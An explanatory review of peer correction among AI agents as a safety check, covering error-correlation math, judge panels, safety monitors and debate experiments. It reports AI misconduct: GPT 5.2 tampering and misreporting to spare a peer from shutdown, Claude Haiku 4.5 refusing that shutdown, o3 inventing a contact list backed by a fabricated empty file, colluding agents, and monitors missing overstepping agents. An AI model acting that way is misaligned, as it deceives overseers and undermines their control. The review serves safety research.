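# Peer correction among language model agents as a safety mechanism

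## What peer correction is and how it can fail

Peer correction among language model agents means that one AI agent criticises, warns or overrules another of similar standing. Companies and researchers build it into groups of agents because the agents produce more than people can read, and because a second agent might catch a mistake, or something harmful, before it reaches anyone. Programmers have long reviewed each other's code in a similar way, and Wikipedia's volunteers undo each other's edits. Unlike these people, many agents run on the same underlying model, so they may make the same mistakes.

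In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents email accounts, file storage and a chat server, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher emailed each of them separately, talked about research, then asked the agent to list its directories and move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did both. Later their owner reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and replied that the request was not reasonable, since the researcher was using the same approach on both of them to probe their file systems. Mira asked the owner whether it should be more like Doug, then wrote that it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher.

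The correction worked, but only after the file had moved and Mira had shown the directories. Doug's warning changed what Mira would do next time but did not undo what Mira had already done. This is also a single exchange, and it concerned a security rule, not harmful content.

### Agents, groups and arrangements

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory or messages, so that it can act as well as answer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning, acting through the tools the surrounding software provides, observing the outcome and starting again. Agents form a group when one can affect another, even if only through a file that both can read. The members may be copies of one design, each with its own context, meaning the text and history it works from.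 Doug and Mira shared a model but responded differently to the same request. Shapira and colleagues suggest that Doug may have spoken up because it had received the same request itself.

Peer correction is any objection, warning, criticism or veto that one agent directs at another of similar standing. It usually takes one of four forms. In the simplest, a reviewer reads one agent's work before it goes out. For example, Copilot, a tool from the code-hosting company GitHub, comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. A panel assigns several reviewers to the same item. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that sends a team of agents to every pull request. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise over one or more rounds. In an open forum, agents post and reply, but none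 is assigned to check the others. Doug and Mira worked this way, as do far larger numbers of agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, with coding tools the main exception.

### The four steps

Correction needs some agent to notice the harm, then to object, then the others to take the objection in, and finally somebody to change or remove the harmful item. The chance of success is a product:

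P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(objection, once noticed) × P(heard, once voiced) × P(changed, once heard)

Peer correction works only if every step succeeds, so its overall success rate can be much lower than that of any single step. For illustration, if each of four steps succeeded four times in five, the whole chain would succeed about two times in five. An experiment that measures only whether agents notice errors can therefore greatly overstate how well peer correction works.

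Whether an agent notices harm depends heavily on the form the harm takes. One agent that Shapira and colleagues tested refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed the same number when someone asked it to forward the whole email thread.

The middle steps, voicing disagreement and responding to it, can fail separately. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), which measured wrong answers, describes two routes to a mistaken consensus: agents that disagree stay silent, or they state their disagreement and no other agent changes its answer. Instructing agents to speak up fixes only the first problem. Models that reason at length before answering often voiced their dissent but then adopted the majority's answer, and the groups recovered more easily when that reasoning was switched off.

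The last step depends on the peer's powers. A peer that can block needs no one's agreement, while one that can only comment needs the author, or someone above the author, to agree with it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* documentation, Copilot by default leaves a comment that does not count toward the approvals a change needs before it can be merged. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has both powers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that can refuse when one agent hands a task to a helper agent, but can only attach a warning to the results when the helper returns.

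Blocking can also stop good work by mistake. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the same system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It turns to a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Doug, by contrast, could only comment, and Mira was free to ignore the comments.

### Three ways to fail

A harmful item can pass through a group of agents unstopped for at least three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

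A shared blind spot is an error or harm that none of the agents notices, even when each judges alone. Conformity is a change in an agent's judgement or conduct caused by what other agents say or do. Collusion is when agents serve their own group's interests against the rules or the people they work for, which they can do just by staying silent. Researchers can tell these apart by showing an agent the same item alone and in the group, then investigating what its silence depends on.

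| Failure | Alone, the agent | In the group, the agent | The silence depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | misses the harm | misses the harm | the kind of harm |
| Conformity | objects | drops or withholds the objection | what the peers say or do |
| Collusion | recognises the breach | helps or stays silent | whether the group gains |

Comparing an agent's behavior alone and in its group may not distinguish conformity from collusion, because in both cases the agent may object in private and stay silent in the group. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to hold the peers' opinions fixed and vary whether the group benefits from the breach. An agent that protects its group may also stay silent in private if it can tell that an overseer will see its answer, which would look like a blind spot. A reasonable way to check for this is to show the agent the same item attributed to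 a stranger, so that its own group has nothing to gain.

Doug and Mira also showed a blind spot. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected the email as a trick. They then confirmed their view by asking the same chat account that the email said had been taken over, and one of them praised the pair's "good redundancy". If the email had been true, both would have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have made them more confident in it. The next section gives a formula for how much a second checker helps when its errors overlap with the first one's.

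The comparison in the table is already a standard experiment for conformity. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered a question alone and then again after hearing that several peers unanimously preferred a different answer. All six remedies tested involved the same trade-off. The better a model held on to its right answers under pressure, the less often it accepted a right answer from its peers when it had been wrong. This matters a good deal for peer correction because an agent that never yields to its peers avoids following them into mistakes but also can't be corrected by them.

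Peer correction can also fail through collusion, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define as cooperation that the designers do not want. They distinguish it from cases where agents should cooperate but fail to. A reviewer that covers for the agent it reviews is colluding in this sense. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's task involved shutting down another model. GPT 5.2 misreported and tampered to a moderate degree. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Both models resisted an instruction for a peer's sake, but the open refusal is closer to dissent than to collusion because the operator can still answer the objection and decide.

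Collusion on a forum can look like genuine popularity. In the simulated social network of *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), one malicious agent posted fake content while others supported it in the comments and suppressed dissent. The researchers had assigned these agents malicious roles, so we can learn from the simulation what to look for, but little about how often collusion would arise unprompted.

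Outside the laboratory, it is often impossible to tell why peer correction failed. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Nobody had tested each agent alone with the same claim, so we cannot tell whether the agents shared a blind spot about files or conformed to what the others seemed to believe. Either way, the case involved a false belief rather than harmful content.

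It matters which failure has occurred because the remedies differ. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models from different makers when agents share weaknesses, and hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has committed to its own when they follow one another. The AI Village group was already mixed, but the error still spread. Neither measure does much about agents that see a breach and prefer to keep quiet about it. That requires an outside check by a test, source, person or authority whose verdict does not depend on the agents being checked.

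### Harmful content, wrong answers and broken rules

Much of the evidence on peer correction concerns wrong answers, meaning answers that disagree with a known right one, because they are easy to score. Content is harmful if it can injure someone who reads it, uses it or appears in it, such as instructions for a weapon or a false accusation against a named person. An agent breaks a rule when it does something that someone with authority has forbidden or has not permitted.

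An output or action can be correct and still unsafe. An accurate recipe for a poison is harmful, but a critic that looks for mistakes will find none in it. Deleting a branch of someone's code may be routine or a serious breach, depending on whether that person agreed.

Peer correction that works on one task may not work on another, partly because the checker needs different knowledge for each. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can test software automatically and errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. Judging whether a text is harmful is usually more like assessing legal work, because a reviewer cannot run the text to see whether it fails.

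Anthropic reports that the same check in Claude Code missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though the second sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, and so failed to recognise that the agent had broken a rule.

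### Why people want it, and what trusting it could mean

The plainest reason for peer correction is the volume of work to check. Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that code review had become the bottleneck. Agents also act faster than people can follow. A second agent usually costs less than an expert's time, although Anthropic describes its panel of reviewers as more expensive than the lighter tool it already offered.

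Human reviewers can also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so to test whether people catch dangerous ones, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and did worse as the session went on. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but the gap is very large.

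The automatic check is a separate classifier, a model that only allows or blocks actions, so the 89% should not be credited to peer correction. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not talk the check into a bad decision, and found that the check did worse on overstepping agents when it could read the explanations along with the tools' output. Peers in a debate or a forum correct each other through conversation, so they do read such explanations and can be persuaded by them.

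In one sense, trusting peer correction means using it as the only safeguard, so nothing else catches what it misses. Even a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets about one in nine through, and someone trying to get past it will look for those commands. Few people openly defend relying on peer correction alone. Anthropic still advises its users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

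Peer correction has a lower standard to meet when it is one layer among several. It has to catch some things that the other layers miss, without making those layers worse. In the experiment with human testers, the testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check had let through, so the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check, which caught far more than they did.

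The other condition is easier to overlook, because people tend to look less closely when they know an agent has already checked something, and a layer can become the only safeguard without anyone deciding that it should. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a change requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. But in a project that requires one approval, turning it on means a change can be merged without any person having read it.

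## How much a second checker adds when models make the same mistakes

If an AI reviewer's approval can replace a person's, the reviewer has to reject some of the bad changes that the author let through. How often it does so depends on its accuracy and on whether it makes mistakes on the same items as the author. Researchers have measured both for language models, mostly on questions with a known right answer and in a few cases on harmful content.

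### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about group judgement in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that learning whether one was right tells you nothing about the others. Then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right nine times in ten, the majority in a group of three is right 97.2% of the time, and in a group of nine about 99.9%.

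Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Voters may not be independent even when they don't influence each other, as in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet may still have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Language models have a lot in common, including training data, training methods and often the prompt, so agents can make the same mistakes without exchanging messages. Any pressure to follow the majority makes them less independent still.

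One repair is to apply the theorem separately to each kind of case, so that voters' remaining errors are independent. But then most voters will get some kinds of case wrong, such as trials where lying witnesses seem honest. When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A blind spot shared by agents is a case of this kind, and adding more agents with the same blind spot does not fix it.

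### How often two checkers miss the same item

Two checkers each read the same harmful items and flag or pass each one without seeing the other's verdict. The first misses a share p1 of the items and the second misses a share p2. E1 is 1 when the first checker misses an item and 0 when it doesn't, and E2 is defined the same way for the second. False agreement happens when both miss the same item, so its rate is the average of E1·E2 across items.

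The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The false agreement rate is therefore p1·p2 plus the covariance of E1 and E2. The error correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and something that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Putting these together gives:

false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

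If both checkers miss 10% of harmful items, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Error correlation ρ | Both miss the item | Caught by the second checker, of every 10 the first misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

In this example, with a correlation of 0.36, the two checkers let through four times as much harm as they would if their errors were independent. The second checker is still worth having, since it more than halves the misses.

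The second checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence, and an operator may have to trade one for the other. Suppose the operator replaces the second checker with one from another company. The correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but the new checker misses 15% of harmful items instead of 10%. False agreement is then 4.3%, slightly worse than before. If the operator instead found a second checker that missed only 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, false agreement would fall to 2.9%.

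### Nine judges, two votes

For larger panels there is a convenient summary, which comes from survey sampling. If n votes are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Nine checkers with a correlation of 0.36 count as 9/3.88, or about 2.3, independent checkers. Adding more checkers never raises this figure above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or about 2.8 in this case.

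*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes.

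The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A simulation in which the judges kept their individual error patterns but made mistakes independently predicted that the panel would be right on about 94%. The judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

The panel still counted as only 2.67 votes on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so unreliable answers for the many ambiguous pairs don't fully explain the low count. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the answers are fixed in advance, the panel counted as 1.99 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators would have counted as four to six votes.

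Effective votes describe how precisely a panel's average vote is known. They don't directly predict how often its majority is right, but the correlation helps predict that. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), forecasts of a jury's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while forecasts that used the measured correlation were off by less than 1.

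A majority vote can even discard a right answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered questions, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote usually went to that option.

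### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two very accurate models will often agree because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models answered wrongly. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that offered more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

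Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy mattered more on the leaderboard with 71 models, where a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with about 2 points for coming from the same company. Company mattered more on the leaderboard with 349 models, where sharing one was associated with nearly 7 points more agreement, compared with only about 1 point for the same increase in accuracy.

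In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Their measure is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unclear.

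Reviewers can also be more lenient toward models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time, but those of a more accurate Llama model only 67% of the time. The same bias could weaken peer correction, where reviewers also usually judge finished answers.

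Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together counted as only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20.

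The stronger models still make the safer pair, because the weaker ones were right only 66% of the time on average. Based on these figures and the formula for false agreement, two of the strong judges would both be wrong on about 5% of items, and two of the weak ones on about 16%. As models improve, a second opinion catches a smaller share of the first model's mistakes, but the first model also makes fewer of them.

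### Whether mixing model families helps

A natural response is to pair models from different makers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same fixed claims, drawn from five datasets that included simple facts, reading comprehension and film reviews. The study mostly used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer.

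With one type of probe, error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate of false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim, differed less, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other type of probe, correlation was again lower across families (0.35 against 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

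One reason is that correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement. The rest was the overlap expected by chance when models err often. Another is that the pairs from different families included some unusually inaccurate models. Once Gorbett and colleagues removed that imbalance, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters a lot, and who made the models is a poor guide to choosing one.

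Kohli's results suggest the same. The panel's three most correlated pairs each paired models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

Mixing strong and weak models increases independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel's effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench items, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The added votes were more independent partly because the weaker judges made many mistakes of their own.

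Reid and colleagues' advice to mix models from different makers is reasonable, but the benefit is small and unreliable. A better way to choose a second checker is to collect items the first one missed, have people confirm they are harmful, and see which candidate catches the most of them without flagging too much harmless material.

### Majority vote or veto

A panel also needs a rule for turning its verdicts into a decision. Under majority vote, it blocks an item if more than half of the checkers flag it. Under a veto rule, it blocks an item if any checker flags it. A veto catches more harm, because a harmful item gets through only if every checker misses it, but a false alarm from any one checker is also enough to block a harmless item.

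The table shows three checkers that each miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The "shared blind spot" column assumes that 3.8% of harmful items are invisible to all three and that their other misses are independent, which gives each pair an error correlation of 0.36. False alarms are treated as independent for simplicity.

| Rule | Harm missed, independent errors | Harm missed, shared blind spot | Harmless items blocked |
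|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three may block | 0.1% | 3.9% | 14.3% |

The veto appears to catch almost all harm when checkers' errors are independent, but when checkers share a blind spot, its miss rate is only about one percentage point lower than the majority's, and it blocks about twenty times as many harmless items. Adding more checkers in that case would never bring the veto's miss rate below 3.8%, and with nine checkers it would block 37% of harmless items. The 37% would be lower if false alarms overlapped, because checkers would then tend to flag the same harmless items.

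Real checkers can be much less balanced. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless content but missed 54% of harmful content. If Llama has a veto, the panel will block at least 85% of harmless content no matter how good the other members are, but under majority voting the other members could outvote it.

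Model judges may more often have the opposite problem when reviewing and approve nearly everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on school pupils' faulty Python programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised that to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

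A threshold of four worked best in that study, but finding it required feedback that people had already labelled. Even with this improvement, the judges missed more than two thirds of the bad feedback. The comments they missed were wrong or confused rather than dangerous, but it's hard to see why judges that approve so readily would be strict when reviewing another agent's plan.

### What agreement cannot reveal

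An operator who sees two checkers agree can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Collecting more scores does not help if all the checkers share the same error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes mathematically how an error common to every checker shifts their average score but leaves the differences between their scores unchanged. If three checkers all rate a harmful reply two points too safe, they disagree no more than they would have without the error.

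A consistency check can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that each accept both share an error. The rate of such cases is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

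The check cannot detect what the researchers call a flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so they look just like those of two models that are right. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check certifies the 6 but misses the other 4. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound on these shared errors is possible without labels or further assumptions.

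In experiments with models' written answers, checking for contradictions revealed 30–78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the check could certify only 2–11%. The check works worst on models trained to answer consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves. For harmful content, one could ask two models whether a reply would help someone make a poison, then ask whether it would be useless for that purpose. If both models wrongly judged the reply harmless, they would answer both questions consistently, and the check would miss the error.

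The researchers also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. It did fairly well on familiar kinds of claim but much worse on datasets it had not seen. Somebody still has to run an outside check on a sample of what the checkers agreed on.

### Measurements on safety judgements

The few studies that have measured error correlation on harmful content asked models to judge fixed texts. None involved agents that could warn or block each other.

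*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On a test set with human labels, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about 3 of them. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3, so on this test set, the safety classifiers' errors overlapped more than those of the average pair in Gorbett and colleagues' study of factual and other claims.

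Stronger models did not help much in a smaller test. Lee and colleagues took ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful, and showed them to other judges. GPT-4o-mini caught none, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. However, the two human annotators often disagreed, and they had not both independently called any of the ten responses harmful, so none of the misses was clear-cut. Ten borderline cases can show that such gaps exist, but not how large they are.

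GPT-4o-mini was more useful on responses Jev was unsure about. It caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones, although it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. This suggests that a second checker adds most where the first is unsure, and least where the first is confidently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found something similar when models graded text against written criteria. Three language models reviewed 84 confident mistakes by another model and repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

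Hossain and colleagues also tested their frontier judges, GPT, Claude and Grok, on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The three models were right 71% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.60, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A majority vote of eleven judges, a mix of frontier and small open-weight models, was right 71% of the time, no better than the average of the three frontier models working alone.

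A separate guard may also catch little that the model it watches doesn't already refuse. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the model had answered. Further training on harmful examples raised this to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples to the training cut that 38% to about 1%, and the guard still caught roughly 90% of the harmful requests. However, it still flagged 30% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 2% before the training.

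## Experiments in which models debate or criticise harmful answers

A guard such as Llama Guard can only pass or block an answer, while a peer in a debate can also explain what is wrong with it so that the model that wrote it can improve it. Peer correction could therefore do more than a filter, but only if models accept good objections to their answers and resist bad ones.

### How a debate round works

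Most experiments on debate follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Each agent receives the same request and answers it without seeing the other answers.
2. The software copies every answer into the other agents' contexts.
3. Each agent reads its peers' answers and writes a new one. It can criticise a peer, defend its own first answer or change it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three in all.
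5. A judge outside the debate, usually another model, scores the answers for safety.

If a user asks three agents how to take revenge on someone without getting caught, one may suggest a plan while the other two refuse. In the next round, each agent reads the others' answers. The first agent may then withdraw its plan, but one of the others may start to help. Debate makes the group safer only if agents withdraw harmful answers more often than they abandon refusals.

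Answers can also get safer for reasons that have little to do with peers. A second attempt gives a model more computation and a chance to reconsider. One participant may be a stronger model that the others copy, or the researchers may have trained the agents further. To show that the peer caused the improvement, an experiment has to compare debate with the same model revising its answer alone.

### Debating with a compromised model

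Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) ran an early test in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*. They gave pairs of models from the Llama-2 and GPT-3 families 100 requests from a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful replies. They instructed some agents to be harmless and set others up to be harmful. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

When a harmful Llama-2 agent revised its answers alone for two rounds, its average score (lower is better) fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Debating another harmful agent lowered the score by about the same amount. Debating a harmless agent lowered it to about 0.43, even when that agent was the same model with a different instruction rather than a stronger model. Roughly half of this larger improvement therefore came from revising, and the rest from the harmless partner.

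Where no agent was compromised, the gains were marginal. The basic Llama-2 model, which had no safety training, improved about as much by revising alone as by debating the safety-trained version. Harmful agents also influenced the others. The safety-trained model's score rose from 0.28 to 0.36 when it debated a harmful agent, and the score of a neutral copy of an early OpenAI model rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when it debated a harmful copy.

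These models are long obsolete, and the classifier was a weak measure of harm. It scored messages for offensiveness, so politely worded instructions for burglary might well have scored low. Chern and colleagues also built it from the safety-trained Llama-2 model that took part in the debates, so both could miss the same harms.

### Debates among ordinary models

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a larger test with models that nobody had set up to misbehave. In each debate, three small models argued for three rounds. The first trio was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model.

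The harmful requests came from two benchmarks. They are direct in HarmBench and made indirectly through a dialogue in CoSafe. In plain debate, all three agents had the same role. A second version added a "devil" that attacked every answer and an "angel" that supported it, whether or not the answer was safe. A third added a Socratic agent, played by GPT-4o-mini, that asked the debaters for evidence, examples and clarification.

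The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

| Arrangement | HarmBench, first trio | HarmBench, second trio | CoSafe, first trio | CoSafe, second trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Revising alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Plain debate | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Debate with Socratic agent | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

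These figures average over all three rounds, including the first, when the agents had not yet read each other's answers, so they understate how safe the final answers were. If first-round answers were unsafe as often as single answers, then with the Socratic agent about 12% of later answers on HarmBench were unsafe in the first trio and 21% in the second.

Much of the gain from plain debate came from letting the models revise their answers, which they could also do without peers. On HarmBench, plain debate lowered the first trio's unsafe rate by 9.9 percentage points, while revising alone lowered it by 5.8. For the second trio, the reductions were 9.7 and 7.4 points. Peers mostly helped the least safe model, Mistral, which gave unsafe answers 48.5% of the time when revising alone and 37.2% in plain debate. Llama, the safest of its trio, did slightly worse in debate (21.3%) than alone (19.1%).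 This resembles the earlier finding that a compromised model gains most from a sound partner.

The Socratic agent had a larger effect than the peers. Asad and colleagues noticed that agents often gave no feedback and did not revise their answers unless they were challenged directly. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with strong safety training, avoided unsafe answers itself but rarely engaged with its peers on harmful requests. In terms of the four steps of correction, such an agent recognises the harm but does not object to other agents' answers. GPT-4o-mini, which played the Socratic agent, was probably stronger than the debaters, and this could explain part of its effect, but a weaker open model in the same role also lowered the unsafe rate.

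Debate also made some safe answers unsafe. Llama and Phi often began with a short, cautious reply, then revealed more in response to their peers' questions and arguments. The devil and angel caused the most changes of this kind. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that debate under deliberate attack can make the outcome much worse, even with models that rejected the same unsafe advice on their own.

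Asad and colleagues also tested a trio of stronger models, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started with fewer unsafe answers and still became safer over the rounds of debate. *MADRA* (2026) describes a system for agents that plan physical tasks, in which a critic evaluates the debating agents' arguments. The system rejected over 90% of unsafe tasks and clearly outperformed a single agent reflecting on its own plan.

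### What memory added

In Asad and colleagues' experiments, agents needed memory as well as debate to reach the lowest rates of unsafe answers. After each debate, Llama Guard labelled every answer as safe or unsafe. If any was unsafe, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong, and the agents could use it in later debates.

The researchers tried four ways of storing these lessons, each combined with the Socratic agent. When the software put the five most relevant lessons into the agents' prompts, the unsafe rate on HarmBench fell from 21.0% to 15.2% in the first trio and from 28.9% to 6.4% in the second. Fine-tuning the debaters on the lessons gave unsafe rates of 14.1% and 12.6%, and doing both gave 6.1% and 2.3%. Turning the lessons into rules that reject similar requests gave 3.6% and 0.2%.

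The last method involves little peer correction when it is used, because it blocks a matching request before any agent answers. Debate still helps produce the lessons, since it reveals unsafe answers that a single attempt would not. When the researchers ended each debate as soon as all the agents gave safe answers, the agents generated 46% fewer responses, but the unsafe rate with written lessons rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

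Llama Guard both triggered the agents' lessons and scored the results. If it missed a kind of harm, that harm would trigger no lesson and would not be recorded as an error, so the measured rate could fall almost to zero while the harm continued. Asad and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on a sample and found it reliable, but Llama Guard 3 did badly in the two tests described in the previous section. Llama Guard is also built from Meta's Llama models, and each trio included a debater from that family.

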